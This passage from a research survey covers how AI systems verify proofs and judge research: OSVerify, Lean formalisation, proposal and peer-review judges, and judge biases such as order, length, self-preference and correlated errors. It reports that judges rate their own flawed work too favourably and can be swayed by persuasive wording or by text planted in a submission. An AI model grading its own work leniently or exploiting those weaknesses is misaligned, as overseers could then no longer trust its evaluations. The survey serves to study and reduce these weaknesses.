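A separate check on Putnam proofs avoids the threshold problem. Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other correct proofs and then applied it to Putnam100. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected none of the proofs, because at least two of the 100 correct proofs used to set the threshold had received 16 out of 16 votes for rejection, which left no usable threshold. This is better evidence for OSVerify than the table, though it covers only one of the three benchmarks.

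Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its correct proofs are official solutions, while models wrote all the wrong ones, so a verifier could do well partly by responding to differences in style. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs, OSVerify's lead over voting is smaller and training the validator doesn't help. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the lack of improvement from training to errors in the remaining wrong proofs that the proposer never found. Both explanations could be true.

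Nie and colleagues chose weak models for these tests, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate a situation in which the problems exceed the verifier's own ability. This is a sensible way to study research-level checking, but it doesn't show how much OSVerify adds to a strong model. With gpt-5-mini on Hard2Verify, voting already rejected 82.9% of the wrong proofs, compared with 85.7% for OSVerify. On FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify's lead over voting was still large, at 60.0% against 42.6%.

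The validator may be more useful than the proposer. When Nie and colleagues used OSVerify's validator to check errors reported by another system, which rewrites proofs as self-contained blocks, the combination rejected 94.4% of the wrong proofs on Hard2Verify at the 5% limit, about ten points more than OSVerify with its own proposer.

### Eleven OpenAI preprints

OSVerify used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to review the eleven OpenAI preprints. The preprints claimed progress on central problems in several fields, including how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. Experts confirmed a mistake in each preprint, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

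This shows that OSVerify can find real errors in difficult research, but not how often it reports false ones. Nie and colleagues don't report how many other errors it proposed that the experts dismissed. All eleven papers had mistakes, so the exercise didn't test whether OSVerify would wrongly reject a sound paper. They also don't say whether GPT-6 Astra would have found the same mistakes if simply asked to referee the papers.

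Whether such papers deserve rejection depends on what the verdict is for. A journal would send back a paper with a repairable error, but a search for new theorems that discarded these papers would lose eleven good results. So OSVerify's list of specific errors is probably more useful here than its pass/fail verdict.

A paper on the Manin constant, a number associated with elliptic curves, offers a better comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. The developers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often OSVerify succeeds where ordinary AI reviews fail.

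### Evidence from outside the developers' group

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished problems from its members' research. In the first round, a majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten problems. The organisers did not grade that round, but they made the second a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how they tested and graded four systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil combines a generator, a critic, a panel of advisers and an agent for computations. According to Liu and colleagues, it solved six of the ten problems in the second round with at most minor revisions.

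*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) also provides independent evidence for checking proofs piece by piece, though it doesn't test OSVerify itself. It used 21 First Proof solutions, some of them by Aletheia, that experts had already graded. A judge that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed presented false mathematics in a convincing, orderly form.

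Sun's own method makes an agent write out each step in detail and name every theorem the step uses. It caught all ten wrong proofs but failed to verify three of the eleven correct ones, a false rejection rate of 27%. In one case, the proof assumed that a certain group could be written as matrices. Experts in that field take this for granted, but the agent didn't recognize the convention and didn't add the assumption. OSVerify's "minor" category is meant to let such omissions through. The high rate also shows why a limit on false rejections is useful.

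### What a formal checker guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof with a small program, the kernel, instead of relying on a model's opinion. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and released it as a Lean formalisation reportedly about 17 million lines long. No referee could read that much, but Ju and colleagues explain that once Lean accepts a proof, referees only have to check that the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it depends on have the intended meaning.

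Formal checking also prevents errors from spreading the way they can in Danus. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a theorem into smaller claims and sends them to several agents, much as Danus does. But Lean first checks that the smaller claims together imply the theorem, and then checks the proof of each one. An agent that misstates a claim may waste a lot of time, but it can't make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem.

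Formal proofs also show how much a model verifier lets through. Rethlas solved an open problem that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, and a second agent, Archon, translated the solution into Lean. Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in the accepted proof and in the papers it cited. A verifier's report of "zero gaps" is clearly weaker evidence than Lean's acceptance, though the gaps don't mean that the proof was wrong, since mathematicians leave gaps too.

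Formalisation used to be too laborious for most research, but that is changing quickly. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two recent papers, one of which answers an Erdős problem whose main case Aletheia had solved. Lean had fully verified the solutions to all but 22 of the 121 theoretical computer science problems in OpenAI's October 2026 collection of AI-written mathematics. Chen and colleagues completed three of the remaining 22, one of which required about a hundred intermediate claims. Fields that depend on concepts missing from Lean's libraries take more work, because an agent has to define those concepts first.

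A reader may learn very little from a correct formal proof. After Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean, solved another Erdős problem, a mathematician wrote *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), with substantial help from ChatGPT, to explain the argument in ordinary language. This brings back the problem of checking prose, but a mistake in the explanation would not invalidate the formal proof.

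The harder problem is checking whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Suppose a theorem says that one constant $C$ bounds a quantity $f(n)$ for every $n$. If an agent reverses the order of the quantifiers and writes that for every $n$ there is some $C$ with $f(n) \le C$, the claim becomes trivial, because $C$ can be $f(n)$. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this claim, but the original theorem would remain unproved.

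Such mistakes are common. Chen and colleagues asked Turing Agent to translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Lean accepted nearly all of the translations as well-formed, but only about 57% to 62% preserved the original meaning. Turing Agent ran on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are not the strongest models available, so the best current systems may do better. Turing Agent has a model compare each main theorem with the original text before any proof begins, so many of these errors got past a model judge.

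The same difficulty can arise with famous problems. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it released about 230,000 lines of Lean with the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that critics disputed whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Settling such a dispute takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean definitions, but that person doesn't need to check the proof itself, because Lean's kernel does that.

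## How model judges of research compare with experts

Most research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so researchers usually test a model judge by checking whether it agrees with experts. This is difficult because experts often disagree with each other.

### Choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

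At first the researchers barely agreed. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared the preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the discussion transcripts, 17% of disagreements involved someone misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

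Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion, and 59% for those held with strong confidence before it. Each group had about 70 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Agreement rose to 83% when the researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points, but fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

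Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The label on each pair is that researcher's preference, and other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time.

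With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, it therefore got only about a quarter right. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

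The human figure is uncertain too, by about nine points either way, but the 17-point gap is probably real. The gap applies to pairs in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. An automated system also has to choose between proposals that are close in quality, and it is unclear whether experts agree on those.

### Approving flawed designs

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the planned experiments can test the hypothesis at all. It used a model to turn ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 into proposals without results. It labelled a proposal sound if the reviewers' soundness scores averaged at least 3, and unsound if they averaged 2 or less. Dropping the cases in between and those where reviewers disagreed left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

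Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The strict prompt told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Model | Prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 59% |
| Average of 12 | Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 70% |
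| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 69% |

Under the standard prompt, the models err heavily towards approval, as the AI Scientist's reviewer does with finished papers. The strict prompt reverses this bias, but average balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) does not change. For most models, then, the strict prompt changes how often they approve plans without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Opus 4.6 is an exception, so it may be worth testing several prompts on labelled examples before using a model to screen plans.

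The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, but the models had not. To check whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still accepted 65% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study did not measure how often a second expert would have agreed, and there is no human figure to compare with the 59%.

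The models notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and inserted experiments that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flaws they miss are presumably subtler. Stronger models have since replaced all twelve models, and the newer ones may do better.

### Predicting reviewers and editors

Whether a journal publishes a finished paper is a public verdict on it. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee 276 papers from finance conferences held in 2024, after its training data ended. Within two years, 6.5% of the papers had appeared in one of the top three finance journals. A paper that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of them, after adjusting for the authors' reputation.

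For both GPT-4o and GPT-5, scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but scores for originality and significance did not. This suggests that models can judge a finance paper's correctness but not its importance, which editors say usually decides the outcome. But 6.5% of 276 papers is only about 18, too few to rule out a modest ability to recognise importance. The overall scores were also tightly bunched around 82 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so an editor could use them to rank papers but not to set a cutoff.

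Comparisons with conference reviewers are more favorable to the models, though less so than they first appear. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that on 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time. Its scores were also closer to the average human score than another human reviewer's were, but a judge can achieve this just by avoiding extremes. If two reviewers give a paper 3 and 7, a judge that always answers 5 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Models do seem to avoid extremes to some extent. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower part of the scale than people did. The models scored accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, did not separate the papers chosen for talks from those chosen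 for posters.

Human reviews are also a noisy standard. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2026 paper correlated at only 0.18. On a sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other but at 0.15 with human scores. Two models that agree on a paper may therefore just share preferences.

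### Judges trained on the record of past research

Three studies trained models on the outcomes of earlier work instead of prompting them for a judgment. Each study used different labels.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to train a judge. The judge received only titles and abstracts, and was rewarded through GRPO when it picked the more cited paper. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models to predict which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belonged to, based on a short pitch with the research question and theory. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), the judge had to predict which of two methods had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published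 comparison.

| Study | Test set | Chance | Experts | Untrained models | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 1,000 pairs | 50% | not tested | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | 120 management pitches | 25% | 41.6% (majority vote) | 31.1% (average of 11) | 59.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 pairs | 50% | 48.9% (majority vote) | not given | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | 1,585 pairs | 50% | not tested | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |

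Tong and colleagues' judge has only 30 billion parameters, and training raised its accuracy from 69.7%. It beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%, not 50%. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, presumably because it nearly always chose by position, so for weak models much of the gain from training may be greater consistency.

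In the management study, the experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Individually, they placed 36.2% of pitches in the right tier. Their majority vote did better, but it produced a clear winning tier for only 89 of the 120 pitches. The trained model's lead over the experts is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favours the model because it had learned from 4,479 labelled pitches, while the experts had no such practice in turning their opinions into tiers. The experts agreed moderately well on which pitches were better, but hardly at all on where one tier ended and the next began.

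Untrained models had a similar problem. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. Gong and colleagues also had the models, but not the editors, choose the better of two pitches. Untrained models did quite well on this test. The best chose correctly in 78.7% of 300 pairs, compared with 84.3% for a trained GPT-4.1. The trained model's lead was 6 points here and 16 points on the tiers, so much of what it learned in training was probably where to draw the boundaries between tiers.

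Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts is the smallest of the three, at 45 pairs. The trained judge got 29 right, and the experts, voting in groups of five, got 22. The results on the 1,585 pairs are much better evidence that the judge learned something, because untrained models were at chance on them even when they could search earlier papers. The judge's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas that other researchers had tested, so it may be less accurate outside published work.

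### Whether citations and journals measure quality

Gong and colleagues object to citations as a label because they build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. Training improved accuracy by at least 8 points both among papers linked to the same academic and among papers on closely matched topics, so the gains don't come only from recognising famous authors or popular subjects.

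Their judge also predicted ICLR review scores (88.5%) and online attention (86.3%) at least as well as it predicted citations. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of general scientific judgment. A judge that had learned what attracts attention could also produce these results, since reviewers, social media users and authors choosing what to cite may all respond to the same things. The data can't separate these explanations, because no label records whether the papers' claims held up.

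Models did better here than in the finance study, where they couldn't recognise importance, probably in part because the comparisons were easier. Tong and colleagues chose pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations, while the finance papers had all been accepted at selective meetings. A model might be able to tell an influential paper from an obscure one but not rank two strong ones.

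Journal tiers have other faults. Editors judge the full paper, including its methods and results, so a good idea with weak data can end up in a low tier. Every paper in Gong and colleagues' data was published somewhere, so the data include no ideas that failed completely. Standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers, and it placed too many pitches in the top tier.

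A judge trained on citations or journal tiers learns what a field has rewarded, so it can help predict how the field will receive a paper. It is less reliable for judging whether the work is correct, and may be least reliable for unusual ideas that the field would undervalue. Experimental results are a better label for whether a method works, but they don't show whether the problem was worth solving.

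There is little evidence so far that such judges lead to better research. Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of their judge to train an idea generator. Three other models chose the trained generator's ideas over the original generator's 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so training the judge on citation data accounted for only part of the gain. Nobody carried out the ideas, and no human experts rated them.

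### Judgment in the middle of an experiment

A researcher also has to judge whether evidence means what it seems to mean. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests this with a standard laboratory problem, and its main score doesn't use a model judge. An agent receives a simulator of heat flow and heating data from an unknown material, and can design four more experiments. It then reports three thermal properties, each with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

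In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacks something that affects the sample, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The "real" sample is itself a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. For a reported range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all on a logarithmic scale, the score is

$$(u-l) + 40\,(l-y)_{+} + 40\,(y-u)_{+}$$

where $(\cdot)_{+}$ counts only positive amounts and lower is better. In one task the true conductivity was 0.70. GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72, which scores 0.025. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 0.80 to 1.75, which scores 2.66. A vague but honest range of 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored 0.60, much better than a confident miss.

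When the simulator lacked some of the physics, Fable 5.2's ranges contained the truth 99% of the time, Astra's 94%, Opus 5.5's 62% at its default setting, and the other models' between 20% and 56%. Opus identified the missing physics in 35% of its attempts, and even in those its ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time. When Astra didn't identify the missing physics, its ranges still contained the truth 82% of the time, largely because it ran gentle or short experiments in which the simulator was accurate.

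Telling three Claude models to widen their ranges had no effect. Describing Astra's strategy to them brought their estimates closer to the true values, but their ranges also narrowed and missed those values almost as often. Longer reasoning helped far more, and Opus reached 97% with about 13 times as many tokens.

Opus also gave a range for a further, hidden measurement, and the measurement fell within that range every time, even though Opus reported wrong properties. A judge that looked only at the predictions would have accepted its work. Weston and colleagues give no human results, so we don't know how often a trained experimenter would make the same mistakes. All the tasks concern heat conduction.

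### When the reference answer is wrong

Exact answers are only as reliable as the people who derive them, unless the answer is built into the task, as it is here. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a leading expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Several of those 49 answers were initially marked wrong, until the experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues had converted the answers to numbers so that they wouldn't need a model judge to compare formulas, but this doesn't prevent errors in the answer key.

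The problem is much larger in older benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors and faulty items from six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a wrong reference answer or a badly posed question, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, a rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same value.

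On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists audited the questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions. For another benchmark, CritPt, they derived their own reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they examined, before they repaired any questions. Its published score on all 70 problems was 32.3%.

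Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 7% of the answers marked wrong are correct, but if it is right 98% of the time, about 71% are. A judge that relies on these references will then mostly penalise correct work, and a generator trained on its scores will learn from those penalties.

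Checking only the answers marked wrong misses any answer that repeats the expert's mistake. A model is unlikely to match the expert's wrong answer by chance when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but both can rely on the same faulty paper. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a broader check for a set of questions written at a workshop. Contributors had to write out their solutions, which exposed a mistake in several cases. They could then all see one another's questions and solutions, and a model reviewed each submission for errors.

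Some of the answers that TASTE counts as wrong may be cases where the researcher chose badly. When a safety researcher and Fable 5 prefer different proposals, the researcher can't settle the disagreement by repeating a derivation, as a physicist could. The most direct way to find out who is right would be to carry out both projects.

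## Systematic errors of model judges and ways to reduce them

Some of a judge's mistakes can be detected without an expert or a reference answer. If a judge prefers proposal A when A comes first in the prompt and proposal B when B comes first, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, whichever proposal is better. Errors like this push verdicts in a predictable direction, so repeating the judgment doesn't remove them.

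### Order of presentation

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders, and had to name a winner. The judge picked the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, so the order decided the winner of those pairs.

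The position that judges favoured depended mainly on the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

These summaries were about equally long and nearly paraphrases of each other, so the judges had little besides order to distinguish them. Order matters less when the answers differ more in quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

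Newer models generally show less position bias, but not uniformly. Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. They ran the reasoning models with reasoning switched off, so these models may do better in normal use. This measure can also miss position bias, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. If a judge sees each pair in both orders and picks the first position both times on a quarter of pairs, and the second position both times on another quarter, it scores zero even though order decided half of its results.

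A judge can also show little order bias on one task and a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest order bias of 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected pairs and no strong preference for either position.

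The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same work wins twice. This doubles the number of judgments, and when the two verdicts conflict, it records a tie without showing which work is better. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these two changes reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. This is a useful gain in consistency, but it doesn't show that the judge became more accurate, because a judge that called every pair equal would also be perfectly consistent.

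Scoring one piece of work at a time doesn't fully avoid order bias, because the rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings under a fixed rubric order with those under a balanced mix of orders. For gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the order removes the systematic part of this error but doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings.

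### Length

Zarei and colleagues set a target length for the summaries, but many first drafts missed it. When the judges compared these drafts, the longer draft won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

A longer summary may contain more information, so not all of this preference is bias. Zarei and colleagues therefore enforced the target length, a tenth of the article's, with a program that counted the words and sent the draft back until it was close enough. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, and winners were about one word longer. One word can hardly sway a judge, so the remaining preference probably has another cause. For example, a model that writes better summaries might also tend to write slightly longer ones.

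Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has largely faded, because the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. Zarei and colleagues, however, found a correlation of about 0.25 before they controlled the length. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b. The material is a more likely explanation. One of two chat answers is often clearly worse, whatever its length, while the summaries were all competent. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and warn against generalising from it.

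Neither study completely isolates the effect of length, since shortening a summary also removes content. A stricter test would be to pad a text with sentences that add no content. Until someone does this for research proposals, it seems safer to assume that length affects close decisions and to limit the length of proposals, as conferences do for papers.

### The judge's own work

A judge is right to prefer its own answer when that answer is better, so tests of self-preference focus on cases where the judge's own answer is wrong.

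In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. They measured how often each judge passed work that failed a criterion, then divided the judge's rate for its own work by its rate for unrelated models' work. On coding problems the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1.

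GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on the coding problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' incorrect solutions. Even a moderate error rate on its own code would therefore give it a large ratio.

There is also a more innocent explanation for self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may be bad at recognising a solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They define self-preference as the average of

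$$s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J(a,b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. Here $o_R$ is the better answer, $o_J$ is the judge's own inferior one, and $o_K$ is an equally inferior one from another model.

On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one with a probability of 28%, but it preferred other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 30%, so it had no bias towards itself. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 54% and 34%, leaving a real preference for its own answers of 20 percentage points, though on only 20 problems. Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for the preference for other models' wrong answers.

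All of those models are now old, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their bias. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty instead, by grouping the coding answers by how hard all 12 judges found them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this result doesn't rule out mistakes specific to GPT-5. A model that misreads a problem will write code for the misread version and may then approve that code as a judge. Such errors would do as much harm as favouritism in a system that reviews its own papers.

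Hiding the author's name seems to help very little when the judge reads written answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and showing the models' names reduced this effect by only about 8%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of generated text, and the self-preference disappeared in a blind test. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made the selection.

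The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar wording or reasoning, which a written answer contains and a bare selection mostly lacks. Removing the labels is still worthwhile, but using a judge from a different model family should help more.

Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference in direct comparisons than in scoring by rubric. This is a drawback of tournaments whose entries come from different models. Self-preference should matter less in a normal Co-Scientist run, because Gemini models write all the hypotheses, but it could have affected the results when the same tournament compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those of other models and human experts.

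### Scores that are too close together

A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5 is using only two grades, so it can give good and bad work the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at a computing task, one successful and one not. It gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons.

In one pair, both attempts rewrote a slow database query. The successful attempt checked that its query returned the same results as the original on the real database, while the failed one tested its query only on a database it had created. Gemini mentioned this difference in its comments but described it as slight, and it gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 repeated evaluations.

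Kwok and colleagues' remedy uses information that the judge normally throws away. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Their method takes the average

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(g)\,g$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of score $g$ on a scale with $G$ steps. If a judge gives one paper a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 otherwise, the paper scores 4.9. If it gives another paper a 5 with 60% probability and a 4 otherwise, that paper scores 4.6. An ordinary judge would most likely print 5 for both.

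For the database query, the averages put the successful attempt ahead in 69 of 100 evaluations, and in 77 with a 20-step scale. The ordinary judge had put it ahead in 12 and tied in the other 88. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have brought its correct verdicts to about 56, so the averages are an improvement, but they also turned many of the ties into wrong verdicts.

Scoring three criteria separately and averaging the results also raised accuracy, to 78.3% from about 76% for the best single criterion. In a full test on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

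Finer scores make ranking easier, but they don't correct leniency. SCALAR's re-scoring showed that pass rates vary with the judge, so each judge needs its own pass mark, based on examples of known quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer judges may tie less often. Leniency has lasted longer. Most models in *SoundnessBench* approved flawed research plans unless prompted to be strict.

### Convincing but wrong

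In Sun's test of proofs, a judge failed to catch two wrong proofs that were orderly and persuasive. To isolate this bias toward persuasive writing, researchers can rewrite a wrong answer in a more confident style without changing its claims and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

A judge that relies on polish will do badly when both answers are polished, so benchmarks with objective answers also test this weakness, though less directly. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 67% of the time, GPT-5.4 81% and Claude Opus 4.6 96%. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, all three scored between 83% and 85%. The newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers, at least to questions that have one. It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's error came from style. Text inside a submission can also influence its judge.

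A reference answer helps because the judge can compare conclusions instead of deciding which argument sounds better. Without one, a judge may in effect use its own answer as the reference. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overrated weaker models, because a wrong answer that matched its own counted as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly. A true reference answer prevents both errors, but an open research question doesn't have one.

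### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong proofs:

| How the judges err | Majority accepts a wrong proof | All three accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Partly together | 13.1% | 10.1% |
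| Always together | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, 10% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that fools all three judges. Each judge is independently fooled by one in nine of the rest, so its total error rate is 20%. Majority voting still helps, but unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct, because wrong proofs receive it more than twelve times as often as they would if the judges' errors were independent.

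For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the judges' rates of false acceptance and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Any two judges in the middle row have a correlation of 0.44, so both accept a wrong proof 11% of the time instead of 4%.

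Real models have correlations in this range. Kim and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

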